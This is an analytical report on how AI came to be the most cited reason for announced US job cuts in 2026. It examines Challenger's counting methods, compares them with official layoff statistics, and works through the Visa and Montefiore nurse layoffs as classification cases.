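# How AI became the most cited reason for announced US job cuts in 2026

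## How US layoffs are announced and measured

In 2026 US employers cited artificial intelligence (AI) for more of their announced job cuts than any other reason. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put AI's share at about 21% for January to September. The figure comes from a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers had announced 573,195 cuts by the end of September, so AI's share comes to roughly 120,000 positions. Because the count covers announcements, it doesn't show how many of those positions had been eliminated by then, or how many ever will be.

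An announced job cut is a reduction in positions that an employer says it plans. Headline writers tend to call it a layoff, although a layoff happens to a particular person on a particular date. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) is about planned cuts counted by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's own *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) has "August layoffs rise 58%" in the headline and "announced 52,881 job cuts" in the first sentence. An announced cut can also consist of closing open positions or withdrawing hiring plans, and CME Group (2025), the futures exchange operator, cautions readers of its economic calendar that the cuts may come at once, later or never.

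### One cut of 1,000 jobs

Suppose that a US company with some offices abroad issues a press release on 10 March. Over the next twelve months it will eliminate 1,000 positions, because AI tools now handle much of its routine work. Suppose also that the plan turns out like this:

- 150 of the positions are vacancies, and the company stops recruiting for them.
- 200 go by attrition, which means that the company does not replace people who resign or retire.
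- 150 belong to staff in other countries.
- 300 belong to workers at the US headquarters, whose last day is 30 June.
- 100 belong to workers at ten smaller US offices, ten in each, who lose their jobs during the autumn.
- 100 survive, because sales recover and the company drops the rest of the plan.

The proportions are invented, but announced cuts do fall into these categories. Moeller (2009), in *Challenger Layoffs Remained High*, a note for the data firm Haver Analytics, pointed out that employers carry out many announced cuts through attrition or early retirement, and that others never happen. Here is how much of the plan each measure would count.

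| Measure | Positions out of 1,000 | When the figure comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | 1,000 | 10 March |
| Challenger report | 1,000 | Early April |
| WARN notice | 300 | By 1 May |
| Unemployment claims | Perhaps 250 | From early July, week by week |
| Layoffs and discharges | 400 | About a month after each month of departures |
| Payroll count | 600 | From early August |

The press release and the Challenger report match because Challenger uses the employer's number unchanged. According to a note under the firm's monthly totals, some employers announce a range, or a cut spread over several years, and Challenger records the announced figure. It therefore counts all 1,000 positions in March, under AI, before anybody has left. Some real plans run much longer than a year. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, a cut that Blumenfeld (2026),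 in *Challenger Report*, lists among the announcements of November 2026.

The 100 positions that are not cut in the end probably stay in the count too. From August through November 2026, each year-to-date total exactly equalled the previous total plus the new month's cuts, so Challenger subtracted nothing for plans that employers had abandoned. It is less clear whether the count includes the 150 foreign posts. Challenger lists each cut by the location of the layoff or of the corporate headquarters, as given by the employer, and publishes no rule for excluding staff abroad. If the company announces only a worldwide figure, the US total may well include all of it.

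A WARN notice is the advance warning of a large layoff or closure that larger employers must give by law. It is named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, which broadly covers employers with 100 or more full-time workers. They must give 60 days' written notice to the workers or their union, and to state and local government, before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. The same rule applies to a mass layoff, defined as at least 500 workers at a single site within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up 33% of the site's workforce. Some states have stricter rules, including New York, which requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more workers and has added a question about automation to its form.

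If the headquarters in the example has 800 workers, the 300 departures are 37.5% of its workforce, above the 33% threshold, and the company must give notice by 1 May. If it has 1,000 workers, the same departures are only 30%, and federal law requires no notice. None of the ten small offices comes close to requiring notice.

WARN filings are piecemeal. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026), compiled for Newsweek, includes notices for 875 workers at Comcast, split between Philadelphia, Washington state and Livermore, California, and for 131 at Family Endeavors in 11 states. One of the largest notices, for 803 workers at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream in Maryland, was for a temporary layoff, so a WARN notice does not always mean a permanent job loss. States receive the filings, so anyone who wants a national figure has to combine their separate lists. LayoffTracker (2026)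 is one public dataset that does this. Layoff Alert's *WARN Act Database* is another, and it covers 48 states and the District of Columbia.

The remaining measures are official statistics, none of which list individual companies. "Layoffs and discharges" is the Labor Department's monthly estimate of how many workers employers let go. It comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the department asks a sample of workplaces how many people left during the month through quits, layoffs and discharges, or other departures such as retirements. The company's 400 US dismissals belong under layoffs and discharges, as do firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs at other companies. The 200 people who resigned or retired belong under the other two categories. The department does not ask why employers let workers go, so it has no AI category comparable to Challenger's.

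Unemployment claims depend on what the workers do next. Some of the 400 will start another job straight away, some will not apply, and in some states severance pay delays the benefit. The figure of 250 in the table is a guess. Claims data have the advantage of being published quickly. The Labor Department released the figures for the week ending 26 September 2026 on 1 October, as 李 reported.

The headline jobs number each month comes from the payroll count. The Labor Department asks employers how many people were on their US payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th. Workers who leave on 30 June are still in June's count and drop out of July's, which the department publishes in early August. If the company pays their severance in instalments, the department keeps counting them as employed until the payments end. The company's US payroll ends up 600 lower, not 400, because an unreplaced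 resignation reduces it as much as a dismissal does. Other employers are also hiring, perhaps some of the same people, and the published figure is the net change across all employers.

So most of the 1,000 positions never become a layoff in the official data. The opposite gap is far bigger, because most people who lose a job do so without any announcement that Challenger would pick up. In the extreme case, March 2020, the Labor Department put layoffs and discharges at more than 11 million. Layoff Alert has 539,329 workers in that month's WARN filings, and Challenger's total for the entire first quarter was 346,683. Restaurants and shops were shutting within days, with no time for notices or press releases. Even in calmer times, a firm of 40 people that lets ten go does not put out a press release.

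### The firm behind the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells outplacement, which is coaching and job-search help that employers buy for people they dismiss. It also sells executive coaching. Outplacement may benefit employers too, since it could help prevent lawsuits from aggrieved former employees, according to Wikipedia's *Challenger, Gray & Christmas*. In 1977, when by one estimate only 40% of major American companies offered outplacement, the firm was already among the oldest and largest in the trade. Its job-cut report is free and advertises the firm to employers who might need its services.

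The published series starts in 1989. Its one weak year is 1992, for which the firm gives estimates that add up to a suspiciously round 500,000. Annual totals since 1992 have ranged from 321,970 in 2021 to 2,304,755 in 2020. The firm has listed artificial intelligence as a separate reason only since 2023, so most of the series can't be used to judge the AI figure.

It is not entirely clear where the firm gets its announcements. CME Group (2026) says the count is based on mass layoff data from state labour departments. The firm must also use other sources, since Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) traces one hospital's cut to a union press release and a local news article. CME also calls the report "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report". This is hard to accept because, in the example above, the Challenger figure comes out about three months before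 the first jobless claim and includes about 750 positions for which nobody will ever file one.

Markets and reporters follow the count partly because of its timing. The September 2026 figures, for instance, came out a day before the Labor Department's jobs report, when people were looking for hints of what it would show. The blog Statistical Ideas (2014), written by a former trader, credited Challenger with highly effective marketing for this timing, but warned that a table built from "anecdotal company news" can mislead about the economy as a whole. Unlike official statistics, the count also lists a reason for each cut. It also remains available when the government's figures are not. When the official jobs report was missing in the autumn of 2025, analysts pieced together the state of employment from other available indicators, Fortune (2025) reported, adding that Challenger's data are known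 to be volatile.

Monthly totals are volatile because a few very large plans dominate them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists nearly 450 separate plans for October and just under 400 for September. The number of plans rose by about an eighth, but the number of job cuts almost tripled, from 54,064 to 153,074. March of that year had only about 350 plans but 275,240 cuts, mostly because of the federal government. A jump from one month to the next may therefore reflect a single employer's decision. The firm also does not adjust its figures for seasonal patterns.

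Still, announced cuts do track employment to some extent. Moeller compared the three-month average of announced cuts with the three-month change in payroll employment over the ten years to the end of 2008 and found an inverse correlation of 67%, meaning that payrolls tended to shrink when employers announced more cuts. The two series shared a little under half of their variation. The link may be weaker in ordinary years, because the decade included the 2001 recession and the start of the next one, when practically every labour market indicator moved together. The comparison also covers only total cuts and total employment, so it can't show whether the reasons given for the cuts are true.

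### Why employers give a reason

US employers sometimes have to explain their layoffs. When a listed company commits itself to a plan with material severance or closure costs, Securities and Exchange Commission rules require it to file a description within four business days, including the facts and circumstances that led to the plan. In a federal WARN notice, an employer has to explain the layoff only if it gives less than the required 60 days' warning. Most announced cuts come with a reason anyway. Challenger listed only 1,912 of the 529,914 cuts announced through August 2026 under "No Reason Provided", although some of the other reasons on its list, such as "Closing" and "Restructuring", explain little.

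The employer also chooses its words for several audiences with different interests. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the July report that naming AI can win over investors while driving away current and prospective employees. A cut blamed on weak sales is bad news to shareholders, but the same cut blamed on AI suggests that the company will do more with fewer people. Staff who stay will wonder whether their own work is next. Customers are another audience, particularly if the company sells AI products and can present itself as proof that they work.

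There is little evidence that investors reward companies for citing AI when they cut jobs. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* cites the shoemaker Allbirds, whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced a pivot to AI, but that was a change of business, not a layoff. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, told Blake that large, profitable companies are using restructuring and AI "as cover to boost profits and appease investors". He offered no data for this accusation of AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. Companies can also have an incentive to hide AI's role, since one that fears for its recruitment or reputation may replace staff with software and call it restructuring.

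Challenger does not determine which of these has happened. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. If the imaginary company had written "restructuring" in its press release, Challenger would have counted all 1,000 positions under a different reason, and no official figure would have changed. Andy Challenger says employers have changed their wording, from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. He expects them to become more careful again as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

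## How the Challenger count put AI at the top

Challenger sorts each month's announced job cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) lists totals for the 26 reasons used from January through August 2026. They add up to 529,914, exactly the number of cuts announced in those eight months. The totals for August alone also add up to that month's 52,881 cuts, as do those in the equivalent table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) for the cuts it covers. Challenger therefore counts each cut once, under a single reason.

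### One reason for each position

Many employers give more than one reason for job cuts. If a company cuts 1,000 positions and blames both falling sales and new AI tools, counting all 1,000 under each reason would make the reasons add up to more than the total. Challenger must therefore either pick one reason or divide the positions between them, and its July and August reports don't explain how it decides. The closest thing to a rule is that it uses a small category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI. This suggests that Challenger looks for a main reason in other cases too.

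The AI total may therefore include cuts in which AI was a minor consideration and leave out cuts in which AI mattered a lot but the employer stressed something else. The problem came up in November, when Procter & Gamble named AI among several reasons and the insurer Allstate called it a factor, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

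In its August report, Challenger wrote that AI was "cited in 116,175 job cut announcements", but the number refers to jobs. The firm lists only a few hundred separate plans a month, so it could not have counted 116,175 announcements in eight months.

Here are the larger reasons for the first eight months of 2026, along with two small ones that will matter later.

| Stated reason | Cuts, January to August 2026 | Share of all cuts |
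|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 116,175 | 21.9% |
| Market and economic conditions | 105,335 | 19.9% |
| Closing | 91,373 | 17.2% |
| Restructuring | 73,649 | 13.9% |
| Contract loss | 42,042 | 7.9% |
| Cost-cutting | 35,873 | 6.8% |
| Acquisition or merger | 16,254 | 3.1% |
| Voluntary severance and buyouts | 10,419 | 2.0% |
| Bankruptcy | 9,667 | 1.8% |
| Demand downturn | 8,714 | 1.6% |
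| Financial loss | 3,382 | 0.6% |
| 15 other reasons | 17,031 | 3.2% |

These categories describe different kinds of things. "Demand downturn" is a cause, "closing" is an event, and "voluntary severance" is a way of getting people to leave. If a factory shuts for lack of orders, Challenger has to choose whether to list the job cuts under "closing", "demand downturn" or "market conditions", any of which would be reasonable.

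The categories also vary widely in breadth. "Market and economic conditions" could cover almost any business with falling sales or rising costs. "Cattle Shortage" entered the table in August with 2,500 cuts, apparently all at the meat company Tyson. Challenger seems to add a new reason when an employer says something specific enough. That makes sense for a record of what employers say, but it means AI's place in the ranking depends partly on how finely Challenger divides the other reasons.

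The AI category is fairly broad too. CME Group (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying of the April figures that the money for the roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the individual jobs. In the June report, Blumenfeld quotes a similar remark about technology companies "reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". On this view, if a company dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power, those job cuts could count under AI even if no AI system does any of their work.

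### The monthly figures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 71,825 announced job cuts attributed to AI from 2023, when the firm began listing AI separately, to the end of 2025. Of these, 54,836 came in 2025. The other 16,989 were about 1% of all the cuts announced in 2023 and 2024. Employers attributed only 142 cuts to AI in December 2025, shortly before it became the leading reason.

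| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share of month | AI, year to date | AI share, year to date | Leading reason in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% | 12,304 | 8% | Not AI in either month |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 27,645 | 13% | AI |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 49,135 | 16% | AI |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 87,714 | 22% | AI |
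| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 101,743 | 23% | AI |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 112,713 | 24% | AI |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 116,175 | 22% | Restructuring |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | 120,136 | 21% | Market conditions |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 121,401 | 20% | Market conditions |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 142,393 | 21% | Market conditions |

The September figure comes from subtraction. Human Resources Director reports 142,393 AI-attributed cuts for January through November, including 20,992 in November and 1,265 in October. Subtracting those two months leaves 120,136 through September, and subtracting the 116,175 recorded through August leaves 3,961 for September. The figure for January and February also comes from subtracting later months. The other monthly figures are Challenger's own, some taken from news summaries. March's, for example, appears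 in a news stream that the data site Trading Economics attached to its older article *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025).

AI was the stated reason for 120,136 of the 573,195 cuts announced through September, or 20.96%, which is the source of the often-quoted 21%. It was the most common of 26 stated reasons, but the other 453,059 cuts were attributed to something else.

Employers announced 100,409 of the 120,136 cuts attributed to AI, or 84%, between March and July, and nearly a third of the total in May alone. Large technology companies accounted for much of the May peak. From August to October, employers blamed AI for only 8,688 cuts, about 6% of all the cuts they announced.

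A few large plans probably dominate the AI total, as they do the whole count. That is a more likely explanation for the total's 97% fall between May and October than an equal fall in AI's actual effect on jobs. An average over several months is therefore more informative than any single month's total, though even the average depends on whether it includes May.

In July, technology companies announced 9,867 cuts, and employers in all industries together attributed 10,970 to AI. Andy Challenger said at the time that technology companies were still giving AI as the reason, and that AI-related cutting was limited elsewhere. In September, technology companies announced slightly more cuts, 10,799, but employers in all industries attributed only 3,961 to AI, so at least 6,838 of the technology cuts had a different stated reason. The totals don't show whether a different set of technology companies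 was cutting jobs by then or companies had changed how they explained their cuts.

November's rebound came largely from a new source, industries outside technology. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons that month, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI came from other industries. Consumer goods makers and insurers were prominent among them.

### When AI took the lead

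The Fox Business article *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reported on 8 June that AI had been the leading reason in March, April and May. AI led each of those months taken separately, but the year-to-date ranking also counts January and February, when some other reasons accounted for more cuts. Restructuring alone accounted for 20,044 cuts in January, more than AI did in the first two months combined.

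The June report gives year-to-date totals for cuts attributed to AI, market conditions and closings. CME Group (2026) gives the May figures for the same three reasons. Subtracting the June figures from the totals gives each reason's total through May, and then subtracting the May figures gives its total through April.

| Year to date at the end of | AI | Market and economic conditions | Closing |
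|---|---|---|---|
| April | 49,135 | 53,058 | 52,187 |
| May | 87,714 | 69,645 | 66,733 |
| June | 101,743 | 82,115 | 78,570 |
| July | 112,713 | 90,075 | 84,630 |
| August | 116,175 | 105,335 | 91,373 |

At the end of April, AI's total was still behind both of the others. It must also have been behind market conditions at the end of March. AI was the leading reason in April, with 21,490 cuts, so market conditions must have added fewer than that during the month. That puts the total for market conditions at the end of March above 31,500, compared with 27,645 for AI.

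AI overtook market conditions in May, when employers cited it for 38,579 announced cuts, against 16,587 for market conditions and 14,546 for closings. That turned a deficit of about 4,000 into a lead of about 18,000. If May were excluded from both totals, AI would have trailed market conditions at the end of August, by 77,596 cuts to 88,748.

AI's lead over market conditions grew to 22,638 announced job cuts by the end of July. It fell by about half in August, when employers attributed 15,260 cuts to market conditions and only 3,462 to AI.

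### Whether AI kept the lead

AI was still the most cited reason for the year at the end of September, as 李 reported. Market conditions, though, were the top reason in each month from September to November. News reports on the November figures correctly repeated that AI accounted for about 21% of the year's cuts, but Human Resources Director, for example, did not say whether AI was still first.

Market conditions had very probably overtaken AI as the most cited reason by the end of November. Employers had blamed market conditions for 105,335 cuts by the end of August, and they added 25,107 in November. Without September and October, that makes 130,442, which is 11,951 short of AI's 142,393. Market conditions therefore overtook AI if employers cited them for more than 11,951 cuts in September and October combined.

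Employers announced 87,275 cuts in September and October, according to totals in *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (Taborda, 2026), published by Trading Economics. The 11,951 needed from market conditions is just under 14% of that. Market conditions accounted for 17% of cuts in May, 27% in June, 24% in July, 29% in August and 33% in November. They would have fallen short only if their share had been unusually low in September and October, when they were the leading reason.

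The leading reason accounted for at least 25% of the cuts in every month from March to August and again in November, though a reason can lead with a smaller share if the remaining cuts are spread across enough other reasons. If market conditions accounted for exactly 25% in both September and October, those two months added about 21,800 cuts to its total, which would have been about 152,300 at the end of November, roughly 10,000 more than AI's.

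Under the same assumption, AI would still have been ahead by about 4,000 at the end of September, but market conditions would have been ahead by nearly 6,000 by the end of October. The gap would have widened in November, when employers cited AI for more cuts than in any month since May but cited market conditions for even more. So the claim that AI was the year's most cited reason was true when the September report came out on 1 October but probably stopped being true within about a month.

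The order could reverse again in December. On these estimates, employers would have to attribute about 10,000 more cuts to AI than to market conditions that month. In May, AI led by almost 22,000.

### How much depends on the categories

Even before the autumn, AI's lead depended on how Challenger divides economic trouble into categories. A "demand downturn" is surely a market condition, and many financial losses result from one. Challenger lists each position under only one reason, so categories can be added without double counting. Adding demand downturn and financial losses to market and economic conditions gives 117,431 cuts through August, 1,256 more than AI.

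The merger isn't entirely fair. A company can lose money in a good market because its managers made bad decisions, and AI also has closely related categories that could be merged with it. Challenger filed 1,353 cuts under "Technological Update (automation)" and 12 under "possibly AI". Adding those brings the technology group to 117,540, which puts it back in the lead by 109. But if tariffs, with 331 cuts, count as an economic condition, the economic group leads again with 117,762.

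Restructuring, cost-cutting and consolidation could also be combined, since they are hard to tell apart from outside a company. Together they account for 110,724 cuts. Adding voluntary severance and buyouts brings the group to 121,143, more than either of the others. There is no obviously correct way to group the reasons, and by August the totals were close enough that which one ranked first depended on the grouping.

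Through July, however, the same combination of market conditions, demand downturn and financial loss accounted for 101,690 cuts, about 11,000 fewer than AI alone. AI's lead in early summer was brief, but a modest regrouping of the categories would not have removed it.

AI's share of announced cuts is a better summary of its importance than its rank as the top reason. Combining the other reasons differently could change the rank, but AI would still account for about 21% of the cuts. That figure would change only if Challenger had counted AI cuts under other reasons, or other cuts under AI.

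### The comparison with 2025

It also took fewer cuts for AI to rank first in 2026 than it would have a year earlier. The leading reason in 2025 was "DOGE Impact", named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's federal cost-cutting programme. Stocktwits' *Layoff Announcements Cross 1.1 Million Through November* (2025) quotes Challenger's figure of 293,753 cuts attributed to it, including both federal employees and contractors. Deseret News (2025) gives the figure for market conditions over the same eleven months, and Blumenfeld gives those for closings and restructuring. The table lists AI's 2026 total alongside these figures.

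| Stated reason | Cuts, January to November |
|---|---|
| DOGE Impact, 2025 | 293,753 |
| Market and economic conditions, 2025 | 245,086 |
| Closing, 2025 | 178,531 |
| **Artificial intelligence, 2026** | **142,393** |
| Restructuring, 2025 | 128,255 |
| Artificial intelligence, 2025 | 54,694 |

Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026, which made it a contender for first place. The same number in 2025 would have put it far behind three other reasons. Market conditions came second in 2025 with 20.9% of all cuts, almost the same share as AI had in 2026.

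AI's share of announced cuts through November rose from 4.7% in 2025 to 20.6% in 2026, because AI-attributed cuts rose by 160% while the total number of announced cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in 2026 would have been 12% of it, still more than double the 2025 share.

Government employers account for most of the fall in the total. They announced 295,273 cuts in the first eight months of 2025 and 22,229 in the same months of 2026. Without them, cuts through August fell 15%, from 597,089 to 507,685. A similar adjustment for the longer period, removing DOGE Impact from the 2025 total, leaves 877,068 cuts, 6.2% of them attributed to AI. From that baseline, AI's share slightly more than tripled, and most of the increase came from growth in the number of cuts attributed to AI.

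Comparing the two Novembers is a simpler way to reach the same conclusion. Employers announced nearly the same number of cuts in November 2025 (71,321) as in November 2026 (75,321), and DOGE played no part in either total. AI-attributed cuts rose from 6,280 to 20,992, or from 9% of the month's total to 28%. Single months are erratic, though, and a comparison of the two Octobers would look very different because employers attributed so few cuts to AI in October 2026.

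Part of the growth may come from how Challenger labelled cuts. The firm filed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025, but only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. If all 20,219 belonged under AI, the AI total for 2025 would be 75,055 instead of 54,836. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 would still be about 90% higher, so labelling can't account for most of the increase. The drop in the "possibly AI" category does show that employers were more explicit in 2026, or that Challenger found their cuts easier to classify.

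Employers may also have relabelled cuts that they would have made anyway, citing "AI" in 2026 where they would have cited "restructuring" in 2025. Announced cuts for reasons other than AI and DOGE Impact fell by a third, from 822,374 through November 2025 to 550,117 through November 2026. That drop was about 272,000, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. Relabelling could therefore account for the whole AI increase, and cuts for other reasons would still have fallen by about 184,000. But the totals would be the same if AI had really caused every additional cut attributed to it and employers had announced fewer cuts for other reasons.

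## How two cuts, at Visa and a New York hospital, were classified

Individual cases show how an employer's wording becomes a label, though the totals can't show how much of the rise in AI-attributed cuts comes from wording. In its July 2026 report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas explained two of its decisions to illustrate how ambiguous AI-attributed cuts can be. It filed about 2,600 job cuts planned by Visa, the card payment company, under AI. It filed 12 nursing jobs cut by Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

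### Visa

On 28 July, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told staff in a memo that the company would cut about 7% of its workforce, mainly in technology and product teams. He gave efficiency as the main reason. Biswas, reporting for Reuters, quoted him as wanting to save money across the company "in order to reinvest in our highest potential opportunities". According to CNBC's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push*, those opportunities included affluent customers, cross-border payments and geographic expansion.

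McInerney also wrote that AI was helping to "shape the way work gets done at Visa". A person with direct knowledge told CNBC that AI was a significant factor in the layoffs but not the only one. Business Today's *Visa Set To Cut 7% Of Staff Force As AI Pushes Efficiency* (2026) reported that AI had reduced repetitive tasks and sped up product development. But in the lines news outlets quoted, McInerney did not claim that AI would take over the work of 2,600 people.

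Weak business is unlikely to explain Visa's cut. NUS BizBeat's *The Visa story is not about layoffs but about two revolutions* points out that Visa reported its strongest quarter on record that same week, with net revenue up 14%. It also notes that Mastercard attributed its own cut, of about 4% of staff, to a strategic review and not to AI.

Challenger treated Visa as the more straightforward of the two cases, and the chief executive did name AI when announcing the cut. The case is less clear if "AI-attributed" is taken to mean that AI replaced people. The memo would have fit "cost-cutting" or "restructuring" about as well.

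Nobody seems to have published how many of the 2,600 jobs were in the US. Wright (2026), in *Visa to Lay Off Nearly 7% of Its Workforce*, reported that Visa had not confirmed the number even for California, its home state. LayoffTracker lists a WARN notice that Visa filed three days after the announcement, covering 320 workers in Foster City, California, effective 1 October. WARN Firehose's *Visa Layoffs & WARN Notices* also lists a notice for 70 workers in Bellevue, Washington, but it is undated and may belong to an earlier round. Together the two notices cover 390 jobs, or 15% of the plan. The US total could be much higher, because small groups of layoffs don't require a notice. WARN Firehose's total of 1,028 workers is not a usable estimate, because it goes back to 2009 and includes employers in Visalia and on a street called Divisadero, apparently because both names contain "visa".

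Challenger probably counted all 2,600 of Visa's cuts, since it records the figure the employer announces. Its July total for financial companies, 3,157 cuts compared with 1,120 in June, is large enough to include them. If Challenger counted them all under AI, Visa accounted for 24% of the month's 10,970 AI-attributed cuts. Without Visa, the AI total would have been 8,370, only 410 more than the total for market conditions.

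### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

If a doctor wants to keep a patient in hospital for three more days, the insurer may refuse to pay unless the hospital can show that the stay is medically necessary. A utilization review nurse finds the evidence in the patient's chart and sends it to the insurer. If the insurer still refuses, the nurse can appeal. This work protects patients from unexpected bills and helps the hospital get paid. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), a partisan article hostile to both the hospital and the union, describes the work in detail.

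Montefiore's 12 utilization review nurses went back to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike. They then had to use software from Datavant, a health data company, that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, told Prism (2026) that they had expected it to be a temporary way of clearing the backlog from the strike. They were still using it after the caseload returned to normal. On 28 May the hospital notified them in writing that their positions would end in 45 days, and it laid them off on 12 July.

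The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), objected before the layoffs took effect. In a press release of 1 July, *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), it alleged that Montefiore was replacing the nurses with AI-powered software and breaking the contract that had ended the strike. Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and discuss the changes with the nurses. The union was concerned that software might drop complicated patient cases that an experienced nurse would pursue.

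Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denied replacing the nurses with Datavant. A spokesperson described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" but, Prism noted, did not address whether it used AI. In Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, another nurse, Ajita Mathew, said managers had claimed that Datavant was not AI and that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer. The nurses could not tell whether "someone" meant a person or a machine.

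Datavant describes its product on its website as an AI platform, which supports the union's version but doesn't prove it. A company that sells AI tools can still supply a particular hospital with a product that contains little AI, and moving records electronically could alone remove much of a nurse's paperwork.

Whether the software is AI matters because of a clause in the nurses' new contract. Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, quotes the clause as applying "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines the nurses' ability to care for patients. Montefiore then has to meet with the union to try to avoid those effects. The hospital probably owed the union a meeting if the software is AI, but this clause did not require one if it is ordinary software.

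The union filed a class-action grievance, a formal complaint on behalf of the whole group that the employer had broken the contract. The grievance was still unresolved in December, five months after the layoffs, when Hughes reported a new argument from hospital executives: they did not know exactly which technology Datavant used, so the AI clause might not apply. If that argument succeeds, an employer could avoid such a clause by buying software from an outside company and not asking how it works. Even if the union wins, the jobs might not be restored, because the clause, as Hughes quotes it, requires a meeting but does not forbid layoffs.

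Challenger said it chose the "possibly AI" label because the hospital had not made clear what product it was using. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), describes the same layoffs as a case that "clearly involves an AI system replacing human nurses". Challenger's label fits the evidence better, given the dispute over the software.

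Twelve jobs make no difference to the national total, but they matter for health care, where employers announced 34,426 cuts from January through July 2026 and Challenger attributed none of them to AI. The only health care cut it had ever attributed to AI was a cut of 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

### The rule behind the two labels

The two decisions suggest that Challenger classifies a cut as AI when the employer links it to AI, even if AI is only part of the explanation. It uses "possibly AI" when new technology seems to have caused the cut but the employer has not confirmed that the technology is AI.

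Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Montefiore doesn't quite fit Challenger's own definition. The "possibly AI" category is meant for employers that give new technology as the main reason for a cut, but Montefiore only made a general remark about investing in technology. Challenger seems to have taken the connection between the software and the layoffs from the union's press release and a local news article.

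The rule can also give the firmer label to the case with weaker evidence of replacement. At Montefiore, the nurses had used a specific program for part of their work for months before the hospital eliminated their jobs. No public evidence connects any particular job at Visa to an AI system. The rule is defensible for a count of stated reasons, since Challenger cannot inspect employers' software, but it gives employers a lot of control over their own labels.

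A hypothetical parcel company closes a call centre and cuts 400 jobs, announcing that "our new customer service platform lets us work with a smaller team". The company doesn't mention AI, but the platform's supplier advertises it as AI. Under the rule, the cuts count as "possibly AI". Small changes to the announcement would probably put them in a different category.

| What the company announces | Likely category |
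|---|---|
| A new platform allows a smaller team (the supplier advertises it as AI) | Technological Update (possibly AI) |
| The same, plus "AI is reshaping how we work" | Artificial intelligence |
| The company is "simplifying" customer service | Restructuring |

The company could be using the same software and dismissing the same people in all three rows. If it chose the vaguest wording, Challenger might never learn about the software unless a union or a reporter mentioned it, as happened at Montefiore.

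### What happened to "possibly AI"

From January through August 2026, Challenger filed only the 12 Montefiore nursing cuts under "possibly AI", compared with 20,219 cuts in 2025. If that category is counted as AI in both years, AI-attributed cuts through November grew by about 90% rather than 160%. The 90% figure is slightly too low if any of the 20,219 cuts were announced in December 2025, or if Challenger has used the category again since August 2026. With the same adjustment, AI's share of all announced cuts roughly tripled, from 6.4% to 20.6%, instead of more than quadrupling.

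In 2025, "possibly AI" made up 27% of the two categories combined. If the proportion had been the same in 2026, about 38,000 cuts would have moved out of the AI category, leaving about 104,000. That is still nearly twice the 2025 figure, so greater openness about AI could explain a large part of the increase but not all of it.

Andy Challenger thinks employers in general became more open, and the near-disappearance of the category fits that view, but this isn't certain. His firm may also have applied its labels differently. On a stricter reading, Visa's memo alluded to AI without tying it directly to the cuts, which is close to the firm's description of "possibly AI".

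A single employer could also account for most of the change. One plan for 20,000 jobs and a few small ones could add up to the 20,219 figure, and large plans often dominate Challenger's totals. The difference between 160% and 90% would then depend mostly on how one company described one cut.

If employers' wording did change, they may have played down AI's role in 2025 and become more honest in 2026, or they may have described it fairly in 2025 and exaggerated it in 2026, which would be AI washing. Either change would move cuts from "possibly AI" to "AI", whether or not AI had replaced any more workers.

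## Technology companies' cuts from March to July 2026

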